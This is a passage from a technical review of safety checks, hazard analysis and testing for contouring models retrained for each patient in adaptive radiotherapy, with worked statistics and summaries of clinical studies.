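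An experiment with knee X-rays shows how much the choice of reference can matter. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis with and without help from an imperfect classifier. The students' accuracy rose with help from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against labels from the public collection that had also supplied the classifier's training data. It rose from 78.4% to 80.8% when measured against the judgments of a separate panel of radiologists, a gain that could be due to chance. The second result is also uncertain because the panel's members often disagreed and judged only 27 of the 50 images clear enough to use. Still, testing a contouring model for drift would require some reference contours that were not made by correcting the model's own.

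### Ways to weaken the loop

The table uses the toy case to estimate roughly what different remedies could do. It keeps the same 1 mm daily error, with 70% of the error left after review, and assumes that the planning contour is correct.

| What the next model learns from | Approved error on day 5 (mm) | On day 25 (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| The latest approved contour | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| The planning contour and all approved contours, equally | 1.2 | 1.7 |
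| The planning contour and the latest one, half each | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| The latest contour, after a second reviewer has removed 30% of its remaining error | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Nothing after the planning scan | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Giving the planning contour a fixed share of the training ties the model to a contour it did not produce. In the oesophageal study, the training kept the three hand-drawn scans in the dataset and also averaged the weights, so that each step took 99% from the old model and 1% from the new. The original weights still make up 95% of the average after five steps, but less than 1% after 500. For rectal tumours, models tuned on all earlier fractions had a lower typical error than models tuned on the first alone, so relying on an early contour can reduce accuracy when the anatomy changes. If the planning contour itself is wrong, continuing to train on it also preserves the mistake.

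A second review between sessions could not change the dose already given, but it could correct the contour before the model trains on it, with no patient waiting. The evidence for such a review is indirect and comes mainly from conventional planning. *Challenges for Quality Assurance of Target Volume Delineation in Clinical Trials* cites an audit of peer review in which 9% of treatments needed changes. In the survey *Physician review of image registration and normal structure delineation*, 35% of respondents at clinics with a formal review of organ contours reported that staff caught serious errors before treatment began, compared with 16% at other clinics. But *Head and neck radiotherapy quality assurance conference for dedicated review* notes that routine peer review may detect as few as 55% of errors when it is superficial.

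The contour a second reviewer starts from probably matters more than the number of reviewers. The consensus of 13 physicians in Essen still contained most of the original error because they had all corrected the same starting contour. *Evaluation of therapeutic radiographer target volume contouring*, a bladder study on an MR-linac, used a partly independent second review. After the session, researchers reset the target to its registered starting shape, and a member of the other profession, doctor or radiographer, contoured it again without seeing the first result. Both reviewers therefore still started from the same contour. Redrawing the target on a scan without contours, at least for a sample of sessions, would remove that influence too, but it takes far longer.

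A third option is to highlight doubtful regions so that clinicians can focus their limited time on them. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, tested this with four oncologists and stored MRI scans of 35 men with prostate cancer. Ten versions of a network contoured each scan, and a coloured map showed where the contours differed. The oncologists first corrected the contours without the map and then, at least four weeks later, with it. Three worked 14% to 33% faster with the map, and the fourth did not measure the time.

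In parts of the prostate where the networks agreed, the oncologists changed 50% fewer voxels with the map than without it. This was the map's clearest effect, although the researchers had expected it to draw attention to uncertain areas. Making fewer changes is efficient if the networks are right, but the study had no independent reference to check this. The oncologists also always worked without the map first, so familiarity with the task may explain part of the change. Ten versions of a patient-specific model trained on the same wrong contour would probably agree on the error. The map would then show low uncertainty there, and oncologists might leave the error uncorrected.

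Comparing contours from different sources avoids some of this. *Automatic contouring QA method using a deep learning–based autocontouring system* found that disagreement between two independently generated contours was a strong sign of an error in one of them, with a detection accuracy above 0.9 for most structures in the female pelvis. A hospital could compare its patient-specific model with a population model that never trains on this patient's approved contours. Even if the two models agreed, both could be wrong, just as three registration programs made the same mistake in the liver session.

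Remedies aimed at the reviewer's attitude have less support. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people checking machine-made labels, participants who viewed AI favourably left more errors uncorrected, and paying the best performers made no meaningful difference. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI, but he cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs.

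The simplest way to avoid the loop is to tune the model only once, on the planning scan, as Feng and colleagues did for prostate cancer. In Kawula and colleagues' abdominal study, training on extra scans improved the bowel contours far more than the liver contours. A hospital could therefore retrain daily only for the organs that benefit, and use a model tuned on the planning contours for the rest.

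## Hazard analysis and automatic checks before the beam is turned on

Clinicians miss some contour errors and only partly correct others, so a hospital needs safeguards that do not depend on one person noticing the error. Staff choose these safeguards with a hazard analysis, in which they work out what could go wrong and where a check would stop it. Some of the checks run automatically in the last minutes before the beam starts. Hospitals have measured how well several of them work in live adaptive treatment, but with ordinary contouring software rather than patient-specific models.

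### Scoring failures in advance

The usual method is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which came to hospitals from industry. Huq, Fraass and colleagues (2016), in *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM*, adapted it to radiotherapy for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. A team of doctors, physicists and therapists maps the treatment step by step. For each step they list the failure modes, meaning the ways it could go wrong, with their causes and effects. They give each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10 and multiply them:

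risk priority number = occurrence × severity × detectability

A high detectability score means that the failure is hard to detect. The table gives some points on the task group's scales.

| Score | How often the failure happens | Effect if nobody corrects it | Share of failures that nobody notices in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | None | 0.01% |
| 5 | Under 0.2% | Limited side effects or underdose to the tumour | 2% |
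| 7 | Under 1% | Potentially serious | 10% |
| 9 | Under 5% | Possibly very serious | 20% |
| 10 | Over 5% | Catastrophic | Over 20% |

The product is convenient for ranking, but it understates differences in risk because the scales are roughly logarithmic. For example, a failure that scores 5 for both occurrence and detectability happens in up to 0.2% of cases and goes unnoticed in 2% of those, so it reaches the patient in up to one case in 25,000. A failure of equal severity that scores 9 for both reaches the patient unnoticed in up to one case in 100. That is 250 times as likely, but the product is only about three times as high.

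Failures with the same product can also differ in severity. For *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026), nine physicists from cancer centres in Ontario scored 63 failure modes in conventional treatment. Treating with the wrong version of a plan and knocking the machine's imaging arm against the couch both had a product of 72, although only the first could be catastrophic for the patient. To account for such differences, Huq and colleagues recommend a second list, sorted by severity alone, and treat any failure with a severity of 8 or more as a priority.

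Rangel and colleagues point out two other weaknesses that matter for patient-specific models. First, the physicists agreed less about detectability than about the other scores, even after discussion, and a plausible but wrong contour is dangerous mainly because it is hard to detect. Second, the product of the scores ignores how many patients a fault affects and how long it lasts. A flaw in an update procedure could affect every model the hospital makes, whereas a therapist's slip may affect one session.

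### What hospitals predicted, and what happened

In *Identifying risk characteristics using failure mode and effect analysis for risk management*, Nishioka, Okamoto and colleagues (2022) listed 153 failure modes for adaptive treatment on an MR-linac and rated 49 of them as high risk. Their team at the National Cancer Center Hospital in Tokyo had over two years' experience of this treatment. Among these 49 failure modes, 31 had a product of occurrence, severity and detectability scores in the top fifth, and 28 had a severity of at least 8. Ten met both conditions, so the product alone would have missed 18. In the daily sessions, contouring, replanning and beam delivery each had 12 high-risk failure modes, more than any other step.

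None of the failure modes specific to online adaptation had a severity of 9 or 10. Nishioka and colleagues explain that staff make and check a new plan at the next session, so a failure in one session has little effect on later ones. Daily retraining weakens this argument, because it can carry a missed contour error into the next session.

*Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy* (Balaji, Wegener and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 such analyses and counted 300 failure modes, about half of them high risk. Human and procedural factors accounted for 144 entries and contouring for 124. Centres new to adaptation often rated a large share of failures as high risk, while experienced centres tended to rate the same failures lower. The review also found that users of Ethos machines without HyperSight cannot inspect the registration that underlies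 the dose calculation, so an error in it may pass unnoticed into the adapted plan.

In *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow* (De Kerf, Barragan-Montero and colleagues, 2025), eight European centres scored the risks of a hypothetical process that prepared a treatment automatically and ended with a manual review. They rated the review and the automatic contouring as the riskiest steps and the technical parts as low risk. They worried most that reviewers would not recognise the software's errors and would lose their own skills over time. These are opinions about a hypothetical process, but they fit the experiment in Essen, where physicians did not correct most of the error in bladder targets.

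*Clinical Practice-Based Failure Modes and Root Cause Analysis* (Zheng et al., 2025) reviewed treatment records from more than 1,000 Ethos sessions for 50 patients receiving pelvic radiotherapy in Rochester, New York. Staff stopped and restarted eight sessions. In four, the second CBCT showed that rectal gas had badly deformed the anatomy. In two, the patient could not hold a full bladder, and in the other two, the software crashed because a contour extended beyond the outline of the body. In a ninth session, the software did not register that the adapted plan was ready, and staff used the scheduled plan after about 20 minutes of work.

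The crashes happened during a consistency check that Ethos runs only after somebody has edited the contours, so automatic contours that staff accept unchanged get the least checking. The Rochester list can include only failures that somebody noticed, so it would omit a misplaced target edge that everyone overlooked. This may be why gas and bladder problems dominate the list rather than the contouring failures that dominate the predictions.

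Wegener, Käthner and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*, compared the failures that staff at a Würzburg hospital had predicted with the 126 irregularities recorded in the first year of online adaptation. Many irregularities matched the predictions, but nobody had foreseen some of them. Almost half of all the irregularities concerned ordinary treatments on the same machine, mainly because staff had to import those plans by hand.

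### Checklists, and the scores they are supposed to lower

Ethos applies the settings chosen at planning to every later session, so one poor choice can spoil every adapted plan. *Mitigating Risks in Cone Beam Computed Tomography Guided Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy* (Rahman, Iqbal and colleagues, 2024) describes a checklist that a hospital in Dallas wrote after more than 3,000 adaptive sessions. Before the doctor reviews the original plan, planners use the checklist to check, among other things, whether the contours and planning rules will still work when the anatomy changes and whether the machine can reach the target.

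With the checklist, the number of failure modes scoring above 150 fell to 1, from 29 according to the abstract or 31 according to the main text. The remaining one was inaccurate contours. The same team scored the risks with and without the checklist, so the drop reflects how much they expected the checklist to help rather than how many errors it prevented.

Another set of scores shows how optimistic such expectations can be. In *Enhancing Safety in AI-Driven Cone Beam CT-based Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy*, Wang, Price and colleagues (2024) scored incorrect contouring during the session at 339. The score fell to 34 after their hospital introduced a standard procedure for the doctor's review, a second look by a physicist, and training. The lower score assumes a detectability score of 2.5, which on the task group's scale means that staff miss fewer than one contouring error in 200. That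 rate is hard to reconcile with the Essen results, even allowing for the researchers' choice of difficult cases.

### Looking for unsafe commands

FMEA asks how each step could fail. But an accident can also happen when no part is broken, for example when a therapist correctly loads a plan that a colleague has just replaced. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for accidents of this kind. The team draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the treatment, the commands they give, and the feedback they receive. For every command, known as a control action, the team asks what would happen if

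- nobody gave it,
- somebody gave it incorrectly,
- it came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or
- it stopped too soon or went on too long.

The team treats any answer that leads to a hazard as an unsafe control action and then looks for its causes. The method suits a new system because the team does not need to know in advance how the system fails.

Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025), in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, applied this method at Massachusetts General Hospital, which was installing Ethos alongside another company's patient record system. They found 119 control actions and 496 ways these could become unsafe. Existing checks would detect 257 of these. The team looked for safeguards against the other 239, including 95 that the existing checks would probably miss.

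Distraction or forgetting was the most common cause (20.1%), followed by rushing (17.2%) and poor training (15.9%). The most common consequence was delay, which is itself a hazard in adaptive treatment because the anatomy keeps changing. Foote and colleagues relied mostly on trained staff and supervision by physicists, and used automation least. Ethos was already highly automated, and many unsafe actions came from people not reviewing its output. Treatment began while the analysis was still under way, so the team could not measure whether the safeguards reduced errors.

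Many of the contouring hazards were rated as moderately detectable because an oncologist reviews the contours before the software makes a plan. Both methods therefore depend on an estimate of how well human reviewers catch errors.

### Applying the questions to a model retrained for each patient

None of these analyses covers patient-specific models, but the STPA questions are easy to apply to them. The control action here is the command to retrain a patient's model after one session and load the result for the next. The failures in the table come from reasoning about how retraining works, not from reported incidents, so any scores for them would be guesses.

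| The command | Failure | Possible effect at the next session | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | An outdated version stays in use | The target follows a contour that the oncologist has since revised | The software matches the model's version to the last session treated |
| Given incorrectly | The software loads another patient's weights | Organs look plausible, but the target's edges follow another patient's contours | A patient identifier in the weights file, and a test on the planning scan |
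| Given too early | Training uses a contour that nobody has approved | Errors that the clinician corrected yesterday come back | Training accepts only the contours behind the plan that staff delivered |
| Stopped too soon or too late | Training ends normally but leaves a worse model | Anything from a slightly poorer contour to a useless one | A comparison of the old and new models on stored scans |

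Overfitting makes it fairly easy to detect when another patient's weights have been loaded. A model tuned on this patient's planning scan should reproduce the planning contours closely, and much better than a model tuned on someone else's scan. A computer can compare the loaded model's contours with the planning contours before the patient arrives. This test confirms that the model belongs to the patient, but not that it will do well on the next scan.

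An outdated version of a patient's model is harder to notice, since its contours may be nearly as good as the current version's. The New York hospital's list includes a similar failure, the use of an old version of a planning template. The team scored that failure at 155, and at 44 once staff had to document every revision. Using an outdated model matters most when an oncologist has deliberately changed the target, because the model will still draw the old target.

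Training on an unapproved contour may be the most misleading failure in the table. If the software saves the model's own contour before the clinician corrects it and then trains on that copy, the model learns to repeat its own output. A test on that scan would show almost perfect agreement even though the clinician's corrections had been lost. Restarted sessions can lead to the same mistake because they can leave two scans and two sets of contours for the same day, only one of which staff used for treatment.

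Something as simple as a misalignment of a few slices between a scan and its contours could make training fail silently. The loss may still fall, because the network learns the misaligned contours. Testing the new model on older scans, whose contours are correctly aligned, should reveal a large misalignment.

### Measures of the network's uncertainty

Automatic checks differ in what they examine: the network's confidence, the scan, the contour, the dose or the machine. Checks of confidence start from the probability that a network assigns to each voxel. To get a better measure, researchers can train several versions of the network and average their probabilities. If p is the average probability that a voxel belongs to the bladder, its entropy is

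H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is 0 when all versions are certain and agree, and 1 when they split evenly. If nine out of ten versions are certain that a voxel is bladder and the tenth is certain that it is not, H is 0.47. A map of H shows the clinician where the contour is in doubt, and the average of H over the contour's edge can be used to trigger a warning.

Uncertainty estimates can miss errors, because a network can give a wrong label a high probability. Fine-tuning probably makes this more common, because long training on one scan pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. An uncertainty map saved oncologists time in the prostate study by Rogowski and colleagues, but nobody has shown that it made their contours more accurate. A hospital can train extra versions of the network overnight, but running them all on the day's scan takes longer unless the hospital has enough processors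 to run them in parallel.

### Detecting an unusual scan

A second type of check ignores the contour and asks whether the scan resembles those the network has learned from. The network condenses each scan into a list of numbers, z. One common measure of how unusual a new scan is uses the Mahalanobis distance d:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ is the average list for the training scans, and C is the covariance matrix of those lists, which measures how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. If z were a single number, d would be its distance from the average in standard deviations. A high d can indicate a metal implant, the wrong scanner setting or a scan of the wrong part of the body.

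A patient-specific model has too few scans for this formula. Four scans can show variation in at most three independent directions, so if the list has more than three entries, C has no inverse. The hospital would have to estimate C from many patients and could then measure distance from either the population's average or this patient's. The two distances can differ because a rectum full of gas, for example, may be new for this patient but common in the population. On such a day the population model may be the better choice, as it was for two men in Rädler's prostate study.

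None of the studies of patient-specific contouring models described so far tested such a rule. Its limit would be difficult to set because, with only a few earlier scans for comparison, nearly every new scan differs from them in some way. A normal distance also does not guarantee a good contour, because a network can draw a poor one on an ordinary scan.

### Comparing two contours

Software can also compare the patient-specific model's contour with one from the population model or another network, and warn the clinician if the two differ too much. Such comparisons worked well in the female pelvis, but most warnings may still be false because most contours are good. For example, if 5% of contours need major correction, as an oncologist judged for the tuned models in the abdominal study, the check might flag 90% of these and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 contours, it would then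 flag 45 bad ones and 95 good ones, so about two-thirds of the warnings would be false.

The population model is a poor comparison for a CTV because it has not learned this oncologist's decision about the target, so its contour should differ from the tuned model's even when the tuned model is right. The planning contour, carried over by deformable registration, includes the same decision and may be a better comparison, though it would repeat any mistake in the original contour.

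Huq and colleagues advise against relying on a single check. How much a second check helps depends on how independent it is of the first. If each misses 10% of errors for unrelated reasons, together they miss 1%, but if both miss the same errors, the second adds nothing.

### Limits on volume and shape

Simple checks of volume have the best record in live treatment. *Quality assurance for on‐table adaptive magnetic resonance guided radiation therapy* (Rippke, Schrenk and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that a hospital in Heidelberg wrote after its own hazard analysis. The program compares the adapted plan with the original and looks for missing slices, large changes in volume, and PTVs that do not match their CTVs. It takes less than a minute and runs while another program recalculates the dose, so it does not add to the patient's wait. Over ten months, it checked 362 adapted plans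 on an MR-linac, and staff had to change nine of them.

| What the check looked for | Plans flagged | Mistakes found |
|---|---|---|
| A structure's volume changed by more than 30% | At least 143 | None in organs at risk |
| GTV, CTV and PTV changed inconsistently | 126 | 4 |
| A gap in a structure | 57 | 4 |
| The machine's total output changed by more than 10% | 62 | 1 |
| Independent dose calculation disagreed | 0 | 0 |

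The mistakes were typical of people working in a hurry. In one session, the GTV grew by 32% and the CTV by 16%, but the PTV shrank by 21% because staff had forgotten the larger margins for some of the targets. In another, they added a 3 mm margin instead of 5 mm. In a third, the CTV grew by 10% but the PTV did not change, because someone had applied the margin to the wrong target. Three of the four accidental gaps were in the GTV or CTV.

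Most warnings were false. Some structures have gaps on purpose, and organs do change volume. Rippke and colleagues deliberately set low limits and considered the extra checking worthwhile. With so many false warnings, staff may start to dismiss them quickly, but the study did not measure whether they did.

A volume limit can also miss serious errors. A contour with the correct volume passes even if it is 5 mm out of place. A contour drawn 2 mm inside the surface of a spherical tumour 4 cm across leaves out 27% of the volume but still passes a 30% limit. Limits based on a patient's own earlier scans could be tighter for a prostate, which hardly changes in volume, but not for a bladder. The position of an organ's centre and its length from top to bottom are as easy to check as its volume.

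### Recalculating the dose

Before staff treat with an adapted plan, a second program usually recalculates its dose with a different algorithm. Physicists compare the two results with the gamma index. With tolerances of 3% in dose and 2 mm in position, its value at a point r is

γ(r) = min over r′ of √[ (distance from r to r′ / 2 mm)² + (dose difference / 3%)² ].

The dose difference is between the first program's dose at r and the second program's dose at a nearby point r′. The point r passes if γ is 1 or less, and the plan passes if enough points pass, often 95%.

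Both programs calculate dose from the same beam settings and the same image of the patient's densities, and neither calculation depends on where the tumour is. If the target contour is wrong, both programs will correctly calculate the dose from a plan aimed at the wrong place, and the plan will pass the check. The second program may also report target coverage, but it measures this on the same wrong contour. In Heidelberg, the recalculation agreed with the original at more than 95% of points in all 362 plans, including the nine that staff had to change.

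In *Evaluation of Calculation-Based Patient Specific QA for Online Adaptive Radiotherapy*, Sibolt, Booth and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for the program Ethos uses. They were early users of Ethos and worked with the manufacturer. They list wrong contours, images and densities among the errors that would pass from Ethos into the second calculation, and rely on trained staff or other software to find these errors.

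The recalculation does detect faults in the dose algorithm or in the transfer of data. Sibolt and colleagues compared it with measurements taken after treatment for the first 45 adapted bladder plans at one hospital. The one plan that failed the measurement also failed the recalculation when they tightened the dose tolerance from 3% to 2%. This is encouraging, but one faulty plan is too few to show how often the recalculation would catch one. They also left aside cases where both programs make the same error, which hospitals have to rule out when they first install the system.

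Faults in dose calculation do occur. *Comparison of dosimetric verification results and plan complexity for treatment plans* reports that version 2.0 of Ethos corrects a known tendency to overestimate the dose under certain small beam openings. But checking the dose calculation tests a part of the process that doesn't change when a contouring model is retrained for a patient.

### Measurements and machine logs

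Physicists cannot measure an adapted plan before treatment because the patient is lying where the phantom, a block of plastic with radiation detectors inside, would have to go. If the patient got up, the bladder and bowel would change and the plan would no longer fit. Measuring the plan after treatment can still reveal a problem before the next session. Like the recalculation, this measurement checks whether the machine delivers the planned dose, but not whether the plan is aimed at the tumour.

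Machine logs provide another check after treatment. While the beam is on, the machine records its output and the positions of the metal leaves that shape the beam. Software uses this record to recalculate the dose the patient received. In Rochester, the log program sometimes froze, and it wrongly reported a failure whenever a treatment was interrupted, because it could not join the separate files. But Crowe and Kairn, in *Retrospective log‐based quality assurance of real‐time MLC adaptation*, reviewed logs from 1,566 treatments on a machine that adjusts its leaves as the patient moves, and found a rare error that the manufacturer then corrected worldwide.

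A limit on the machine's planned output produces many false alarms on Ethos. In 10% to 15% of the Rochester sessions, the adapted plan's output differed from the original's by more than 20%, often with no obvious change in the anatomy. The doses were correct, and the differences seemed to come from random variation in the optimiser.

The second CBCT is the only one of these late checks that images the patient again. Staff in Rochester stopped four sessions because of gas seen on this scan. Ethos does not require it, and *Intra-adaptational changes in online adaptive radiotherapy* warns that many hospitals may leave it out. The scan can also give the clinician another chance to notice a misplaced target, but only if somebody compares the contour with the anatomy again rather than only checking for movement.

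### What to do when a check fails

A check is useful only if staff have a safe alternative when a model or contour fails it. If a patient-specific model fails its overnight test, the hospital can go back to the previous version or to the one tuned on the planning scan. If the contour looks wrong during the session, the clinician can switch to the population model or registration, or draw the contour by hand. It makes sense to agree on the order of these alternatives and the limits for using them in advance, because the patient's bladder keeps filling while staff decide.

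The scheduled plan is a fallback for a later stage, when the adapted plan is missing or unacceptable. In two Rochester sessions, the adapted plan had spots receiving more than 150% of the prescribed dose, against a goal of 107%, because the target extended beyond the machine's reach. The advantage of the scheduled plan in such cases is that staff have had days to review and test it. It also protects the patient if optimisation fails or the software develops a fault during replanning.

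Treating with the scheduled plan does not protect against a change in anatomy, which was the reason for adapting. It can also be worse than a conventional treatment with the same plan, because Ethos positions the scheduled plan automatically, by maximising the overlap between the day's targets and the original ones, and staff cannot adjust the match. In two patients described by Zheng and colleagues, the lymph node target was larger than the prostate bed target and largely determined the match. One patient's plan underdosed the back of the prostate bed, and the other's underdosed the front and overdosed the rectum. In a conventional session, therapists could have aligned the prostate bed by eye.

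Because the match uses the day's target contours, a wrong contour could also shift the scheduled plan to the wrong place. The Rochester list includes no published case of this, but the risk follows from how the alignment works. A clinician who distrusts the contours should therefore correct them before choosing either plan. If that isn't possible, staff can take the patient off the couch and start again, or treat with the original plan in a conventional session and align it by hand.

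## Testing a procedure that produces a new model for every patient

A hospital can test a population model on many past patients before using it, but it cannot do the same for a model retrained every night for one patient. The model that contours Thursday's scan is trained the night before, and the hospital could measure how well it will do only on scans the patient has not yet had. A course of 25 sessions may use 25 models, each for a single scan.

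The hospital can test the update procedure in advance. This fixed procedure produces each model and covers the starting network, the training data and settings, the checks on each new model and the fallback when a check fails. Testing it on many patients shows how often it leads to a bad contour. Each new model still needs its own checks, because staff can't tell from a low failure rate whether today's model is one of the failures.

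### Replaying past courses in time order

Researchers can test the procedure on stored scans by replaying each course of treatment in its original order. The computer tunes a model on the planning scan, then uses that model to contour the scan from fraction 1. The software releases the approved contours for fraction 1 only after it has saved the model's contour. The researchers then score the saved contour against the approved ones, which the computer also uses to train the model for fraction 2. The model for fraction j can therefore depend only on scans and contours up to fraction j − 1.

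Information from later in treatment can easily leak into training. If researchers divide scans at random between training and testing, a model tested on fraction 3 may have trained on fraction 4 of the same patient. The choice of settings can also leak information. In the Smolders study, the best length of training differed widely between patients, so reporting each patient's best result would give an accuracy that no hospital could achieve. Researchers should choose the settings using other patients before the test begins. Wang and colleagues chose the weight of their consistency term using five held-out patients, but did not make clear whether these were among the 20 whose results they reported. If they were, the results may be slightly too good.

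*Incorporating patient-specific information for the development of rectal tumor auto-segmentation models* is a good example of a replay. Its models learned only from earlier fractions, and Kensen and colleagues chose the settings on other patients and reported the worst result as well as the median. They selected ten test patients who all had contours on a second MRI taken after treatment, and balanced the group for how hard the tumours were to see, so the sample was not random. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but the failure rate may differ from the rate in an ordinary clinic.

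A replay should also include the checks and fallbacks. If a check rejects a new model and the software returns to the previous one, the replay should score the previous model's contour. The results should also include sessions in which training crashed. Training involves random choices, such as how to warp each scan, so the same scans can produce slightly different models. Running the whole replay several times would show how much this affects the results.

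Adaptation can make many cases worse without changing the average, as it did in the heart MRI experiment, so researchers should also report each patient's worst session and the share of patients whose contours got worse. To calculate that share, they need to decide in advance how large a change counts and what to compare with, ideally the method the clinic would otherwise use. They should also report the share's uncertainty. In Rädler's prostate study, tuning made the rectum contours worse in two of nine men, so the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 60%.

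### How many patients a test needs

Suppose that a replay of 20 patients finds no serious failure, such as a contour that misses a large part of the target. If a share p of all patients would have such a failure, the chance of seeing none among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 patients, p is 14%. If about one patient in seven had a serious failure, 5% of studies this size would still find none.

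The Wang study had 20 patients and 530 scans. The formula assumes that observations are independent, but scans of the same woman share her anatomy, her planning contours and, with daily retraining, the history of her model. If none of the scans had shown a serious failure, using n = 530 would therefore give a misleadingly low figure of 0.6%. A woman with unusual anatomy might have a failure at most of her sessions, and a study of 20 women could easily include nobody like her.

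Statisticians allow for this by reducing the number of scans to an effective number:

effective number = total scans / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of scans per patient, 26.5 on average, and ρ measures how strongly failures cluster within patients. It is 0 if they don't cluster and 1 if each patient's scans either all fail or all succeed. The correction is approximate when failures are rare, but it shows how much the clustering matters.

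| Clustering within patients (ρ) | Effective number of scans | Highest plausible failure rate per scan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 530 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 149 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% |

ρ cannot be estimated from a study with no failures, so the cautious choice is to count patients rather than sessions. Even if the 0.6% were right, it would be easy to misread because it is a rate per session. If sessions were independent, a 0.6% risk at each of 26 or 27 sessions would give a patient about a 14% chance of at least one failure.

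Showing that fewer than 1% of patients have a serious failure requires about 300 patients with no such failure, or about 470 if one patient has one. The patients must resemble those the hospital will treat, so testing 300 men with prostate cancer would provide little evidence about the failure rate in cervical cancer. The main studies of patient-specific contouring tested between one and about 25 patients for each type of cancer. Studies this small can measure typical accuracy, but not the rate of rare failures. A single hospital would need years to collect enough patients with a less common cancer.

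### Whose contours count as correct

Every score in a replay measures agreement with somebody's contour. The UK Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) points out that a manual contour is only a surrogate for the truth. This matters more for patient-specific models than for population models, because the same person often draws the contours used for training and for scoring.

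An observer might draw the lower edge of a tumour 3 mm too high at fraction 1, then copy that contour to each later scan and edit it without correcting the lower edge. A model tuned on fraction 1 learns the same error. Measured against the observer's contours, its error at that edge is zero, while a population model that finds the true edge has an error of 3 mm, so the less accurate model scores better there.

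Kensen's reference contours could contain some of this bias, because one therapist drew all of a patient's contours by adjusting the one from fraction 1. Part of the measured gain from tuning may therefore be agreement with that therapist's habits. Such agreement can hardly explain most of the gain, because the population model often missed the tumour completely, and a difference in drawing style would not cause that. But tuning on all earlier fractions lowered the median HD95 by less than 2 mm compared with tuning on fraction 1 alone, and the therapist's habits could account for some of that small difference.

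With a CTV, some of the tuned model's agreement with the first observer is intended, because the model should follow the oncologist's decision about what to treat. To separate that decision from drawing errors, researchers could describe it in words to a second observer, such as which lymph nodes to include, who would then outline the scans without seeing the first observer's contours. If the tuned model's advantage over the population model shrinks when measured against the new contours, part of that advantage came from the first observer's habits.

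The Royal College of Radiologists suggests testing against a consensus contour, a statistical combination of several contours, or treatment contours that at least two clinicians have checked independently. It also recommends judging software against the normal variation between observers. If two experts' contours typically lie 3 mm apart, a test against one of them can't show that a model with a 2 mm error is better than one with a 2.5 mm error. A consensus helps only if the observers worked independently, which the physicians in Essen did not.

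Drawing every scan twice would take too long, but doing so for a random sample from each patient would be enough to estimate the bias. Markers implanted near the tumour, like those in the Ethos bladder study, provide a reference that doesn't depend on anyone's drawing habits, though they show only a few points, not the whole edge.

### Professional guidance on models that change

In May 2026, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published advice for hospital physicists, *Clinical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Medical Imaging and Radiotherapy*. Several professional bodies endorse it, including the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) and the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO). It describes two rounds of testing. In acceptance, physicists run the manufacturer's test data to confirm that the installed software performs as specified.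 In commissioning, they test the software with the hospital's own patients, scanners and staff. Physicists should repeat both rounds after a model update.

The IAEA also covers fine-tuning and continuous learning, but for models adapted to a hospital rather than to each patient. After tuning, physicists repeat the acceptance test, and the results on the manufacturer's data should stay broadly similar. A large change suggests that the hospital's data differ from the data used to build the model. For commissioning, physicists must exclude every patient whose data were used in the tuning.

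Neither rule works if a hospital applies it literally to a patient-specific model. A network deliberately overfitted to one patient may do much worse on the manufacturer's patients without being faulty. Leaving out everyone whose data went into the tuning would exclude the only patient the model is for. Repeating the tests after every update would also be impractical, since Wang's method produces a new set of weights for each of 530 scans.

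The rules make more sense when applied to the retraining procedure. A new starting network, a different learning rate or a changed check would count as an update and require new tests, but routine overnight retraining would not. The acceptance test would run the procedure on a fixed set of stored treatment courses, and the results should stay similar from one version of the procedure to the next. This is an interpretation of the IAEA's advice, which does not discuss models retrained for each patient.

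ESTRO and AAPM agreed on 19 statements in *A joint ESTRO and AAPM guideline for development, clinical validation and reporting* (2024), whose topics include adaptive treatment and model updates. The British recommendations also appeared in a journal, as Mackay, Banfill and Bernstein's *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring* (2026). The American Society for Radiation Oncology has set up a task force to recommend how to evaluate and commission AI tools, according to its magazine, ASTROnews (2026).

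An ESTRO working group has also written a standard form for documenting models, which Barragán-Montero, Huet-Dastarac and colleagues (2026) describe in *AID-RT*. The form has 198 fields, 131 of them required, and can run to more than ten pages when completed. For a fine-tuned model, it has fields for the base model and the tuning method. A hospital could complete the form once for the update procedure, since filling in the whole form every night would be pointless. It could then keep a short record of each patient's model, with the version of the starting network, the scans used for training and the results of the checks.

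### Commissioning with whole courses

The Royal College of Radiologists recommends commissioning tests with at least 20 local cases for each treatment protocol, including some with unusual anatomy, previous surgery or metal implants. For a patient-specific procedure, each case has to be a whole course of treatment, because a single scan cannot test updates to the model. Local testing is necessary because results don't transfer reliably. *Quantitative Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found significant differences in performance between contouring products and between patients.

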